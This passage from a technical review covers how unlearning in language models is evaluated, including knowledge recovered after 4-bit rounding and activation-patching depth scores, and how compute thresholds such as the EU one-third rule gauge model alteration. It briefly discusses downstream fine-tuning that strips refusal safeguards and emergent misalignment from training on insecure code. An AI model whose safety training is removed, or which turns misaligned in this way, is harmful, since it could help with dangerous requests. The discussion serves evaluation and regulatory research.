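Membership tests use the model's confidence to distinguish forget-set texts from similar texts it was not trained on. Ideally, the AUROC would be 0.5 for a model trained on neither set. In practice the two sets are rarely similar enough, so evaluators compare the result with that of a model retrained without the forget set. The test can catch a model that has only been trained to output "I don't know", because it may still assign higher likelihood to the original texts. It can also catch a model that overcorrects and assigns forget-set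 texts much lower likelihood than unseen ones. But a model passes if its confidence happens to be similar on both sets, even if it retains information from the forget set.

### Recovery after 4-bit rounding

Rounding a model's weights can't add information about the forget set. If a 4-bit copy of an unlearned model scores higher on that knowledge than the 16-bit version, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE. On average, unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed, while their 4-bit copies retained 83%. These averages are for unlearning methods that also protect performance on the retain set, either by training on it or by penalising KL divergence from the original model there. Rounding to 8 bits changed the scores little. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more careful 4-bit methods, restored about as much knowledge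 as simple rounding.

The table shows some of their results for the Harry Potter novels. Each cell gives the score before and after 4-bit rounding. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant of DPO that treats forget-set texts as bad replies.

| Model | Reciting passages | Questions about the novels | Questions about the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
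| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Before rounding, the two models with a KL penalty recited about as little as the retrained one. After rounding, they resembled the 4-bit copy of the original in all three columns, and even regained the general ability they had lost during unlearning.

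Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200, so that the points of a 4-bit grid are 25 apart and those of an 8-bit grid about 1.56 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 11, the 4-bit grid rounds both values to 0, and the change disappears. The 8-bit grid rounds them to 9.4 and 10.9. Some weights start close enough to a rounding boundary for a small change to push them across it, but with a change of 1 and a spacing of 25, only about 4% of weights do. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) also measured the changes and found that typical unlearning updates were too small to cross the boundaries.

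The right target for the averages of 21% and 83% is the retrained model's score, not zero. In the one case they work out, Zhang and colleagues divide each score by the original model's score at the same precision. On that scale, averaged over reciting and answering questions for both text collections, the retrained model would have kept about 38% before rounding and 50% after. The unlearned models therefore went from well below the retrained model to well above it. This is still a serious failure, but a smaller one than the rise from 21% to 83% suggests.

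Results from 2026 vary more. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods on TOFU and found no recovery after rounding to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, models that had forgotten something recovered part of it, while scores on retained material hardly changed. The study measures fragility as the recovered amount divided by what was left before rounding, which makes thorough forgetting look fragile because the divisor is close to zero. The method that produced the most forgetting had the highest ratio, 18.9, but only 0.008 was left on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model recovered about 0.15.

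*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeats the MUSE experiment and describes the same failure, but its own scores barely show it. It lists 16 scores on forget-set material for four methods that protect the retain set. At 4 bits, 13 of these fell, two stayed at zero, and one rose by a point. Several of the models had forgotten so little that there was nothing to recover. But gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set left a model that recited none of the novels, and its 4-bit copy recited none either. Zhang and colleagues saw recitation rise from 0 to 17.9 with the same method. Recovery therefore seems to depend on how the developer ran the unlearning, as well as on the method.

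Newer methods can resist rounding better. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised the score for reciting news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for answering questions about them from 19.4 to 28.8. Both stayed below the scores of a retrained model's 4-bit copy, 20.1 and 35.4, so the increases don't show that the model retained information it should have lost. *KUDA* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also describe methods whose forgetting largely survives rounding, although *KUDA* reports some loss of general ability at 4 bits.

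Larger changes to the weights help unlearning survive rounding to 4 bits, but they can damage the model. When Zhang and colleagues made larger updates to selected parts of one model, its 4-bit copy no longer recited the novels, but the 16-bit model scored only 0.2 on a truthfulness test, against 35.1 with the ordinary version of the same method. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit copy should run the forget and retain tests on that copy. The original model also needs testing at 4 bits, because rounding lowers its scores too.

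### Gradient ascent and collapse

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes the forget set less probable. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and the weights it changes also support everything else the model does, so the model can lose all its abilities.

In the table above, gradient ascent alone keeps its perfect forgetting score after 4-bit rounding, but its score on the retain set is also zero. The model doesn't reproduce the novels because it can't answer anything. Abitante and colleagues got the same zeros on both text collections. A ranking based only on forgetting and robustness would put this unusable model first.

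Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, tested ten unlearning methods on models that process both images and text. Gradient ascent had the highest robustness score, 0.881, but its utility was 0.066, compared with 0.421 before unlearning. The researchers suggest that the apparent robustness may partly reflect a general inability to answer. Robustness should therefore count only if the model has retained its utility, because when the two scores are averaged, high robustness can offset a collapse in utility.

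### How researchers test the metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They required a good metric to be both faithful and robust.

A faithful metric can distinguish models that contain the knowledge to be forgotten from models that don't. The test uses 30 models trained on the facts to be forgotten, presented in different forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and 30 models trained on similar material without those facts. Faithfulness is the metric's AUROC for separating the two groups.

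For robustness, they took about 400 unlearned models and left out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric didn't consider unlearned. They then rounded the remaining models to 4 bits. If a metric rises after rounding, it must have overlooked knowledge that was there before. Let $m$ be the metric before rounding and $m'$ after it, with higher values for more knowledge. The score is

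$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\ 1\right)$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 gives 0.25, while any fall gives 1.

The other robustness test is relearning, in which both the unlearned model and a retrained reference train briefly on the forget set. Some gain is normal because even a model that never knew the facts will learn them. A faster gain in the unlearned model suggests that it had kept something. If $\Delta_{ret}$ and $\Delta_{unl}$ are the two models' gains on the metric, the score is

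$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{ret}}{\Delta_{unl}},\ 1\right)$$

If the reference gains 0.3 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Dorna and colleagues combine the scores with harmonic means, so a metric scores well overall only if it does well on every test.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeats the tests with stricter formulas that also penalise a metric if it falls after rounding or recovers too slowly in relearning. Rounding can garble a model's replies, which lowers text overlap regardless of how much knowledge the model retains. The table shows the scores from Dorna and colleagues, and its last column gives the overall score under the stricter formulas. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing.

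| Metric | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall | Overall, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Text overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
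| Membership test (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength ranked first of the six output-based metrics in both versions, but the order of the others depends heavily on the formula. The membership test ranked last in one version and fourth in the other, with almost the same score as exact memorisation. The truth ratio was the most faithful of the six in both versions but did poorly on relearning.

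Both studies used the same benchmark and the same small model, so extraction strength may not be the best choice elsewhere. Chen, He and colleagues compared 13 metrics on models that process images and text, and got a different ranking. BLEU came first and a version of ROUGE second, although both only compare wording. Their comparison didn't include extraction strength.

### Measuring knowledge inside the model

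A metric based on outputs can only detect knowledge that affects those outputs. Lee and colleagues look for knowledge in the hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next. Their unlearning depth score uses activation patching, copying hidden states from one model into another. The method uses the original model, a retrained reference and the unlearned model.

At one layer, the evaluator replaces the original's hidden states with those of the retrained model, just where the original is about to produce the answer. The original's log-probability for the correct answer falls, because the inserted states lack the fact. The size of this fall, $\Delta^{ref}_l$, shows how much knowledge of the fact the original holds at layer $l$. The evaluator then does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states and gets a fall of $\Delta^{unl}_l$. If the unlearned model has truly lost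 the fact, the two falls should be equal. If it still has the fact, the original can read it from the inserted states, and $\Delta^{unl}_l$ is close to zero. The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{ref}_l \cdot r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{ref}_l}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta^{unl}_l}{\Delta^{ref}_l} \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

The calculation includes only layers where $\Delta^{ref}_l$ exceeds 0.05. Suppose two layers have reference falls of 0.5 and 1.5 and unlearned falls of 0.1 and 0.6. The ratios of unlearned to reference falls are 0.2 and 0.4, and the depth is (0.1 + 0.6)/2.0 = 0.35, so the model has lost about a third of what it should have.

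Lee and colleagues compared this score with 19 other metrics on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. It had the highest faithfulness, 0.97, and the highest overall score, 0.95. Unlike most of the other metrics, it uses a retrained reference, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason it did best. Giving membership tests the same reference didn't improve their faithfulness.

Lee and colleagues also used the score to expose a model much like the one with the lighthouse keeper. It was trained to say "I don't know", and its average depth was only 0.08. Depth reached 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 for names, book titles and descriptions. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training changes only the output.

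To compute the score, the evaluator needs the weights of both models, a retrained reference, and facts with short, known answers. Without the reference, the unlearned model's drops alone still rank methods in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994), but the scale no longer has a point that means "as if never learned". Capping the score at 1 also hides excessive forgetting. The score's reliability was tested only on TOFU with the 1-billion-parameter model, which doesn't establish that it works for knowledge from general training. Such knowledge may be stored in many more places in the model than facts from 20 invented biographies.

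Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure where unlearning has changed the model, without trying to measure whether the knowledge is gone. For each weight, they calculate how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's loss on a given set of texts. They square this sensitivity and average it over the texts, which gives a list $F$ with one entry per weight. The change due to unlearning is

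$$\text{internal change} = \frac{\lVert F_{original} - F_{unlearned} \rVert}{\lVert F_{original} \rVert} \times 100\%$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the ordinary length of a list treated as a vector. They compute it for three sets of texts: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For hazardous biology, the related material includes ordinary college biology. A well-targeted method should change the model much more on the forget set than on the other two.

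They applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. The table shows four of these, with accuracy losses as a percentage of the original accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy lost, forget set | Accuracy lost, related | Internal change, forget set | Internal change, related | Internal change, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
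| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |

Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU, which scrambles the model's hidden states on forget-set texts. Adaptive RMU and gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set by similar amounts, but gradient ascent changed the model about 30 times as much on general text. The margin of error on that figure is as large as the figure itself, but gradient ascent also raised perplexity on general text about a thousandfold, so it did damage the model.

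The finer distinctions between methods are less certain. Ataee and Triantafillou classify RMU as partly targeted and adaptive RMU as not targeted, because RMU changes the model's internals more on the forget set than on related material, while adaptive RMU does the reverse. But both differences are smaller than the margin of error for the related material, which exceeds one percentage point. The classification also depends on the model. RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B, and in Zephyr-7B it affected related material at least as much as the forget set.

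Internal change doesn't predict which abilities get worse either. Across the 12 methods, the gap in internal change between the forget set and related material was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy (−0.13). DPO, for example, changed the model's internals a lot on related material, but accuracy there fell by only 6.6%. Either the change was harmless or the questions didn't test the abilities it damaged.

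The relearning results are the clearest evidence that internal change does not prove removal. After brief retraining, RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget set and adaptive RMU regained 30. Across 11 methods, those with a larger internal change on the forget set tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). This is partly because three methods had forgotten almost nothing and so had little to regain. But if a large internal change meant that the knowledge was gone, the correlation should have been negative. The collapsed models, including the one from gradient ascent, regained about one point at most, so their collapse again made them look robust.

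Small internal changes are also hard to interpret. On TOFU and the MUSE news articles, most methods barely changed the measure. Ataee and Triantafillou note that this could mean unlearning failed, or that it successfully removed something that had left only a slight trace. Lee and colleagues tested whether a related sensitivity measure could detect knowledge. Its faithfulness was only 0.71, and it was the least stable of their 20 metrics under 4-bit rounding. Their measure compared models with a retrained reference and used only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights, so the result doesn't apply directly to TRIAGE.

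Ataee and Triantafillou say that knowledge may be gone, suppressed or rerouted after such a change, and that nobody has a ground truth for where a model stores it. They recommend using their measure to choose which models need further behavioural or relearning tests. For hazardous knowledge, where failed removal could do the most harm, there is usually no retrained model. Without one, researchers can use the depth score to compare unlearning methods, but not to show that any of them has removed enough.

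## Estimating change from the size of the alteration

A developer who is still planning an alteration has no modified model to test, and a regulator may never get access to one. Both can still gauge the size of the alteration by how much computation and data it takes, how many weights it removes, or how many bits per weight it leaves. These figures take almost no effort to obtain, and the European Commission has based a legal threshold on one of them.

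### What can be counted

Pacchiardi and colleagues list which quantities exist for which alteration:

| Alteration | Money | Compute | Amount of data | Variety of data | Other measures of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Size of the weight update, number of parameters changed |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same two, plus features of the teacher model |
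| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strength of unlearning |
| Pruning | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Strength of pruning, such as the share of weights removed |
| Quantisation | No | No | No | No | Strength of quantisation, such as bits per weight |

The last row applies only to the simplest rounding. GPTQ's rounding depends on sample texts, and Google had to train its Gemma 3 models further to make them tolerate 4-bit rounding.

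Any of these quantities can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model. A hundred million tokens is a large addition for a model trained on one billion tokens but a tiny one for a model trained on 15 trillion. To measure how varied the data is, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest simple word statistics or the spread of the examples over ADeLe's demand levels. Monetary cost is the least stable measure, because a hardware discount changes the price of a run without changing the resulting model.

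They also warn that methods differ in efficiency, so the same resources can produce different amounts of change. In experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, for example, supervised fine-tuning on number puzzles ruined a model's chat replies, while GRPO on the same puzzles left them intact. Counting the puzzles would therefore not have distinguished the two resulting models.

They also warn that adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them. Teaching a model a new language takes a great deal of text, but anyone can destroy its command of a language in seconds by setting enough weights to zero. A threshold that suits additions will therefore be too lenient for removals.

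These proxies work best when the developer keeps the model and the method fixed and varies one setting. For example, the number of layers that Dutta and colleagues deleted from Llama2-13b predicted its flips on MMLU well. The proxies are less reliable for comparing methods. Helcig and colleagues found that the placement of the rounding points also affects a copy's overlap with the original, so a buyer can't judge how close the copy is from "6-bit" alone.

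### How much compute fine-tuning takes

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

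Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/150,000 as many. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for \$2.50 an hour, the fine-tuning run takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and costs about \$8.

The rule describes ordinary training of all the weights. LoRA doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights, which lowers the factor from 6 to about 4. It therefore saves only about a third of the operations, although it trains less than 1% of the parameters; it saves more in memory. In distillation, the teacher has to process the text too. A teacher with 70 billion parameters adds 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the whole run takes about four times as many operations as plain fine-tuning on the same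 text. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the replies it learns from, often several per prompt.

So the same 100 million tokens can take from 3.2 × 10¹⁸ to 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, for reasons unrelated to how much the model changes. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A developer who raises the learning rate tenfold usually gets a very different model with the same compute.

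### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", also have to assess and reduce that risk. But the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address this gap.

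Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, 50,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning run. When a developer trains all the weights of the same model, $N$ cancels out, so the rule amounts to a limit of 5 trillion tokens, one third of 15 trillion. At the prices assumed above, reaching the limit would cost about \$420,000, compared with \$8 for the fine-tuning run.

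If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original's compute, fallback values apply:

| Original model | Fallback threshold (operations) |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fallback is about one-seventh of the real threshold, though it would still allow training on nearly 700 billion tokens. Most models in each class took more compute to train than the figure their fallback is based on. The fallback is therefore usually the stricter limit, which gives modifiers a reason to find out how much compute the original model actually took.

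The Commission justifies the relative threshold on grounds of equal treatment. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be stricter for anyone who modifies a large model. The draft guidelines set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. A developer would have reached it after training an 8-billion-parameter model on 62.5 billion tokens, or a 400-billion-parameter model on only 1.25 billion. Under the final rule, the limit for either model would be 5 trillion tokens if the original had been trained on 15 trillion.

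The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The rule seems not to have changed by October 2026. The official page listed no revised version in May, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still gave the one-third criterion in late August. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but the dates may be mistakes. It reports no new threshold for modifiers. The Commission expects to revisit its approach. It acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

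The threshold is of limited use for measuring behavioural change. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, it applies only to outside modifiers. If the original provider trains its own model further, the result always counts as the same model. Whether an alteration creates a new provider therefore depends partly on who makes it.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also leave open whether successive alterations are counted together. A company might train a model further in four rounds, each using 10% of the original compute. No single round reaches a third, but together they come to 40%.

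It is unclear whether compute alone determines if a change is significant. The guidelines call the compute threshold an "indicative criterion", which leaves room for other evidence, and Orrick's lawyers read it that way. The European Commission's more narrowly worded *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. If a company removed a model's safeguards with a small training run, it could cite the FAQ in its defence, and the Commission could cite the guidelines in reply.

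### For and against a compute rule

A developer can calculate the compute at no cost before starting the run, and so know whether the duties will apply. The figure is also hard to dispute. Two engineers with the same training logs might count different things and get figures that differ by a factor of two, but that makes no difference for a run 50,000 times below the threshold. People can dispute much more about a capability profile, including the choice of tests, the prompts and the grader, and nobody knows the result until the model exists.

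Compute also suits some of the duties well. One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that anyone who exceeds it has probably used a lot of data, which matters for the copyright policy and the data summary. For those duties, compute doesn't need to predict behaviour. A modifier who exceeds the threshold by accident doesn't face a heavy burden, at least below the level of systemic risk, because the documentation only has to cover the modification.

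The Commission's argument about systemic risk is harder to defend. The Commission expects a model modified beyond the threshold to pose significantly different risks from the original, which the original provider couldn't have foreseen. That may well be true, but the rule also implies that smaller modifications don't normally matter, and small fine-tuning runs can change a model's behaviour drastically. In the emergent misalignment experiments, 6,000 examples were enough. If each had 500 tokens, the total would be 3 million tokens, and the limit for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is about 1.7 million times higher.

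The compute rule is most obviously weak at detecting the removal of safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse requests for help with acquiring chemical weapons, where a downstream developer could override that training. Since removal takes less effort than addition, no threshold near a third of the original compute would catch this, and one low enough to catch it would also cover nearly every hobbyist who fine-tunes a chatbot. The rule is therefore a poor way to decide whose model needs a new safety test, though it is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents about new training data.

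### Other legal triggers

Williams and colleagues compare three broad policies. Regulators could place duties on downstream developers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities. Criteria would limit these duties to developers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Regulators could instead require the original developer to build in safeguards and restrict what others may change. Or they could add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules.

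Lack of information is a problem for each policy. Downstream developers may know too little about the original model to recognise what they have changed, and the original developer can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and, once original developers are regulated, requirements on them. They would add direct duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to unacceptable levels. Rules for original developers don't depend on a measure of change, but they may leave the regulator unable to intervene when the safeguards fail.

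Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. They borrow a method from engineering in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and how easily someone would notice. The scan could flag a small run on medical advice that falls below the compute threshold. But the team has to foresee the risk, and few teams would have listed "praises the enslavement of humans" as a possible result of training on insecure code. Hacker and Holweg also want both parties to test their models and the original version to stay available, so that testers can check whether a harmful output comes from the original or from the modification.

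For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the AI Act already has a different trigger, "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives several examples involving little or no training. An HR department might lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which could shift the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Or a company might write a prompt that makes a general chat model rank CVs, and so become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights.

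The three kinds of trigger respond to quite different cases:

| Case | More than a third of the compute? | Distance between capability profiles | New purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code | No | Possibly small | No |
| Training on another 5.1 trillion tokens of general text | Yes | Depends on the results | No |
| A prompt that turns a chat model into a CV filter | No | Zero, because the model is the same | Yes |

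None of them reliably catches the first case, which would take a test of propensities.

The word "foresee" in the high-risk rule suggests that a provider could instead declare a range of planned modifications and have them assessed in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered this for general-purpose models. It would require a guarantee that a given amount of fine-tuning can't change behaviour by more than a given amount. They know of no technique that provides one and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. CERRE adds a case in which even a planned update isn't safe. A hospital routinely recalibrates its risk-scoring system, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems, for anaesthesia and post-surgical monitoring, take its scores as input. Their developers validated them on the old scores, so they may perform worse even though nobody has altered them.

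### The size of the weight update

Anyone who has both sets of weights can measure how far the alteration moved them, without running either model. A common measure is

$$\text{relative update} = \frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are the original and modified weights and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. If a layer had only the two weights 3 and 4 and training changed them to 3.3 and 4.4, the update would have a size of 0.5 against an original size of 5, or 10%.

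The size of a weight change doesn't determine how much behaviour changes. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the weights move a long way but the outputs stay exactly the same. Training rarely does this, but there are commonly directions in which the weights can move with little effect and others in which a small step has a large effect.

In unlearning experiments on the Harry Potter novels, forgotten text returned after the weights were rounded to 4 bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlearning updates so small that rounding erased most of them. If so, rounding moved the weights further than unlearning did. Yet rounding reduced the original model's ability to recite passages far less than unlearning with a KL penalty did. A ranking by weight distance would then be wrong about which alteration affected recitation more. Unlearning pushes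 the weights in a direction chosen to change those outputs, while rounding errors point in no particular direction and partly cancel.

Comparing alterations of the same kind should be easier, but the evidence for this is also modest. In the toy experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the best measure of weight change explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL did. Such a measure would still be useful for a quick first check, although results from a small image classifier are weak evidence about language models.

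### The shape of the original weights

Instead of measuring the update, a developer might look for signs in the original weights that a model will forget easily. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested this idea on 108 small models that they had trained themselves, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables. They concentrated on the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final hidden state into a score for each token, and on its effective rank:

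$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the matrix's total strength that lies in its $k$-th independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, because the matrix behaves almost as if it had a single direction.

Models were fine-tuned on Python code and then tested on how well they still predicted general text. How much they forgot was largely independent of the effective rank of their weights. The fine-tuned models had similar losses on general text, regardless of their rank or original performance, so the models that started out better forgot more. A model's original loss on general text was therefore a better indicator of forgetting than its effective rank.

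Effective rank was a better guide to the effects of quantisation. Among the smallest models, those with a low rank degraded more when quantised with GPTQ, but the pattern was inconsistent among the largest. Two other geometric measures added little. Kulkarni and colleagues found that rank depends heavily on training settings such as batch size, and they recommend comparing it only between models trained the same way, alongside tests on real tasks. All their models are tiny by current standards, so a large model might behave differently. But developers currently have no good reason to expect these measures to predict forgetting.

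### Repeated runs of one recipe

Compute, data and the number of trained parameters describe the training procedure, and two runs of the same procedure can produce different models. Each run uses a different random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters.

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) measured how much results vary when the same fine-tuning recipe is repeated. They fine-tuned nine models, from the early BERT to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, to detect made-up answers to questions. They used four amounts of training data per model, which gave 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. When they trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples, most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did hardly better than guessing.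 All 59 runs had the same compute, data and number of parameters, so no proxy based on the recipe could have identified the failures.

This puts a ceiling on what such a proxy can explain. Let $V_b$ be the variance between the average results of different recipes and $V_w$ the variance between runs of the same recipe. Even a perfect recipe-based proxy can explain at most this share of the variation between individual models:

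$$\frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}$$

If four of five runs score 0.97 and the fifth scores 0.50, the standard deviation within a recipe is about 0.19. If the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ceiling is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.035), or about 22%.

Readers can't tell from published model descriptions how large this variation is. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Only three reported results from more than one run, and none reported how often training failed. One good run is weak evidence that a recipe is reliable, because a recipe that fails 90% of the time still succeeds one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that a recipe fails less than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 runs without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Even that result may not carry over to new data. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, one recipe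 that never failed on its original task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related one.

A yes-or-no detector can collapse to guessing, but a chat model's general abilities probably won't, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller differences between runs are likely to be more common there. Choi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that differed only in their random seed had similar accuracy but gave different individual answers and behaved differently on unfamiliar data.

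Simple rounding and magnitude pruning don't have this problem, because they involve no randomness and give the same copy every time. Testing one 4-bit copy made by simple rounding therefore covers every other copy made from the same original model with the same software settings. If a developer instead repeats a fine-tuning run for each customer, they have to test every copy.

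## Testing a proxy and choosing a threshold

A developer who has to test a new copy for every customer will want a proxy that takes little compute. Before anyone relies on one, someone has to alter a set of models, run both the proxy and the full evaluation on them, and check how well the proxy predicts the full evaluation's results.

### A protocol in five steps

Pacchiardi and colleagues outline such a study for regulators. It covers one method of alteration at a time, such as rounding or supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The researchers would:

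1. choose indicators that describe the alteration, such as bits per weight
2. plan experiments that vary these indicators systematically
3. apply the experiments to several models
4. measure the distance between the capability profiles of each original and its altered copies
5. set a threshold for the indicator, if it predicts that distance well enough

In their example, the researchers would quantise GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits, once with rounding points symmetric about zero and once without, which makes 18 copies. Running the ADeLe battery on these and the three originals would take about 340,000 answers. Suppose regulators count a copy as a new model when its profile distance from the original reaches 0.5, and the 6-bit copies lie about 0.2 from their originals and the 4-bit copies about 0.8. The threshold would then fall between 6 and 4 bits.

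Nobody could do this for every method, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with the popular ones: quantisation, distillation, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with LoRA.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the protocol. Felicio came closest, varying compression systematically but measuring changed tokens instead of capability profiles. Nikolić and colleagues ran benchmarks, but on copies that other people had made. It is therefore unknown whether bits per weight, or any other easily measured indicator, predicts the distance between profiles.

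Anyone who uses the protocol should also choose newer models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and would probably fail most of the battery's questions at any precision, so the scores in its profile couldn't fall much. A harder problem is that the protocol doesn't define "well enough".

### Holding out methods and model families

A threshold looks more accurate than it is when researchers test it on the models they used to set it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) proposes a score, computed from a model's internal activations, that should reveal whether someone has altered its safety training. The researchers derived their cut-offs from 14 models. Any pass mark between 3.5 and 4.5 then classified all 14 correctly, but they warn that this doesn't show how well the score would work on other models. When they left out one model at a time, accuracy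 was well below 100%. They call for a test on an independent set of models, with new prompts.

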